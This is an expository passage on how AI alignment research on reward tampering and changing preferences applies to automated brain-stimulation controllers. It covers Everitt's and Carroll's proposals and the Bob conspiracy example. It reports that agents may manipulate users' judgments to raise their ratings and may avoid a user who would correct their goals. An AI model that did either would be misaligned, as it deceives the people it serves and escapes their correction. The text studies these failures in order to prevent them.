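A clinical controller would estimate how ill the patient is from her ratings, sleep, activity and video, and would maximise the estimated improvement. This works only if the controller sometimes gets accurate evidence of how ill she is. In the grid, the agent can get such evidence by clearing its camera and looking again. The closest clinical equivalent is a rating taken when stimulation is not affecting the patient's judgment. Turning stimulation off may not provide one, because it can cause a rebound in mood.

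**Keeping the current reward function.** The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent should judge every future outcome by the reward function it has now. If S is the state of the world and Θ is the set of standards used to judge it, then at time *k* the agent replaces

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

with a sum over the times still to come, in which every state is judged by Θₖ. Changing the standards later gains the agent nothing, because it does not use the later standards to evaluate its plan.

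For a patient, this would mean recording her standards before stimulation starts. She might say that a day with six hours of washing deserves 2 out of 10 and a day with one hour deserves 8. If a setting later makes her so relaxed that she rates a six-hour day 9, the controller would still count that day as 2.

Clinicians could do this for washing, sleep or hours at work, which they can measure without asking her. They could hardly do it for dread or sadness, because the controller has to rely on her reports of those feelings, and the current can affect what she reports. Her earlier standards also date from when she was ill, and approval given before surgery has the same weakness.

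An agent that plans for the possibility that its standards will change has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present standards will always apply does not avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. Clinicians would want the second kind of controller, because a patient who is getting better may have good reasons to revise her goals.

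**Learning that the agent cannot influence.** Designers can have the agent learn the intended standards by a method whose expected result does not depend on what the agent does. This is an alternative to protecting the present standards. In direct learning, the agent treats what the user really wants as a fixed unknown and everything the user tells it as evidence. Distorting the evidence does not change what the user wants, so the agent has no reason to do it.

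The agent then needs a model of how the evidence arises. For a stimulator, the model would give the probability of each rating, given the patient's real improvement and the current setting. If the controller had a correct model in which setting C adds 7 points to every report, it could correctly infer a benefit of 2 from a report of 9. But a benefit of 9 with no distortion predicts the same report. If the controller starts by assigning the two explanations equal probability, they will still be equally probable after a thousand ratings of 9.

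Everitt and colleagues recognise that the agent cannot learn this relation from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer has to supply the relation. In DBS, the designer would already need to know how each setting affects each patient's answers, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

Direct learning can also give an agent a reason to seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user. A stimulator might learn most by repeatedly switching itself off and comparing the patient's answers with and without stimulation. That could be very distressing for someone whose depression returns within days.

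**Counterfactual feedback.** The agent can also use the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It acts in the real world but scores the outcome by the standards people would have had if the agent had left them alone.

In a clinical version, researchers would ask what this patient would think of her present life if nobody had stimulated her brain. No one can observe that, but researchers could estimate it from similar patients who received sham stimulation, or they could ask people with the same illness and no stimulator to judge her week from films and diaries. Both methods would work better for visible behaviour than for feelings, and other people's standards may differ from hers.

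The estimate also requires the causes of her judgment to work the same way with and without stimulation. But months of stimulation may have changed her brain, and she may have learned something from being in better health. A patient who has learned to enjoy company might value a noisy dinner that she would once have dreaded. The controller would ignore this new preference, because she would not have formed it without treatment. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that the agent may disregard a real update that would not have happened under the harmless policy.

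**Decoupled approval.** Everitt and colleagues also mention methods that use feedback on hypothetical situations, sometimes called decoupled feedback. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed one such method, decoupled approval, in 2020. The agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, and it selects the two separately. If the action it takes distorts the person's judgment, the distortion does not favour that action in particular.

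Settings A, B and C from the earlier table show how this could work. Their reports exceed the real benefit by 1, 0 and 7 points. Each time, the controller applies one of the three at random and asks the patient about another random choice from the three, so the setting she judges is usually not the one she is on. If her answer is the real benefit of the setting in question plus the distortion from the setting she is on, then on average

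rating of a setting = its real benefit + (1 + 0 + 7) / 3

All three settings gain the same 2.7 points. The averages are 8.7 for A, 7.7 for B and 4.7 for C, so the controller chooses A, even though every answer given under C is badly distorted.

This proposal is the most practical, because clinicians could try something like it. They could film the patient on each setting, record how long she spends on her rituals, and later ask her to judge those records while she is on a different setting. This resembles asking a patient to judge two periods twice, once with stimulation on and once with it off. The method needs records good enough to judge from and enough time for each setting to take effect. It also exposes patients to poor settings at random.

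The arithmetic works only if the distortion is the same whichever setting she is judging. If C makes her especially fond of C, some of the bias returns, but only when she judges C while on it. A patient can also still want a setting after it has been switched off. Synofzik's patient was on 3 volts when he asked for a higher setting that would make him a little happier. Under decoupled approval, his request would have counted in favour of stronger stimulation.

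Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers who prevent tampering must still specify a good reward function. Several of these remedies require clinicians to choose whether to rely on the patient's judgment before treatment, with the stimulator off, or as it would have been if the patient had never been stimulated.

### Which self the controller should serve

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should do when its actions change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. The usual model gives a person one fixed reward function, R. They instead let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change the person's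 state.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He strongly objects at first and rates the first exposure −100. But that exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps his ratings total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him.

The model is easy to apply to a stimulator. In an invented case, a patient values a day with the current on at −2 when she is not under stimulation, and at +3 once the current has changed her outlook. In either state, she values a day with the current off at 0. The controller must choose between ten days on and ten days off, and her outlook changes after the first day on.

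| Whose judgment counts | Ten days on | Ten days off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient as she is on each day | −2 + (9 × 3) = 25 | 0 | On |
| The patient as she was at the start | 10 × −2 = −20 | 0 | Off |
| The patient as she is at the end | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 | On |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best by the standards of every state the patient could reach. Recording her state more accurately would not resolve the ambiguity, because even with exact data on how she would judge every day in every state, the controller would still need a rule for which judgments to use.

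The numbers could equally describe the woman in Amsterdam or a depressed man who dislikes the stimulator because he believes nothing can help him, but is glad of it once he recovers. Many people would switch the current off for her and leave it on for him, although the table is the same for both. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, whose story they can change to make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. A controller that receives only the scores cannot distinguish the two kinds of case.

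"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for a system that serves someone whose preferences change. Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at the time can reward the system for making them easier to please. Using only their initial preferences avoids that but can lock those preferences in. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and it keeps encouraging them. A stimulator that kept to the standards of a severely depressed patient could make the same mistake.

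Another of the eight gives reward for influence only when the influence is unambiguously desirable. A clinician could apply the same idea by accepting only settings that a patient prefers both with and without stimulation. Relief from compulsions would often pass this test. The setting that made the woman in Amsterdam happy would fail if she had rejected it once the current was off. But someone whose depression makes every future look worthless could go untreated under this test.

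Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives have flaws. Some lead to undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many situations they permit only inaction. The objectives conflict because they give authority to different versions of the person, and comparing their results cannot establish which version should have it. People who disagree about whether approval should come before or after treatment would also disagree about which objective to program.

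Changing how far ahead the system looks helps only partly. Over a long enough period, and under fairly weak conditions, a system that maximises ratings as people give them will always have an incentive to influence those ratings. A stimulator judged on the next five years, for example, could gain more by slowly lowering the patient's standards than by producing a sudden high. Shortening the period can create different incentives, since a stimulator judged on the next five minutes would favour the sudden high.

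Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A patient and her doctors could also manage without one. Before handing the settings to a controller, they could agree, for instance, that it must never keep a setting on which she sleeps less than five hours a night or washes for longer than she did before surgery, however highly she rates it.
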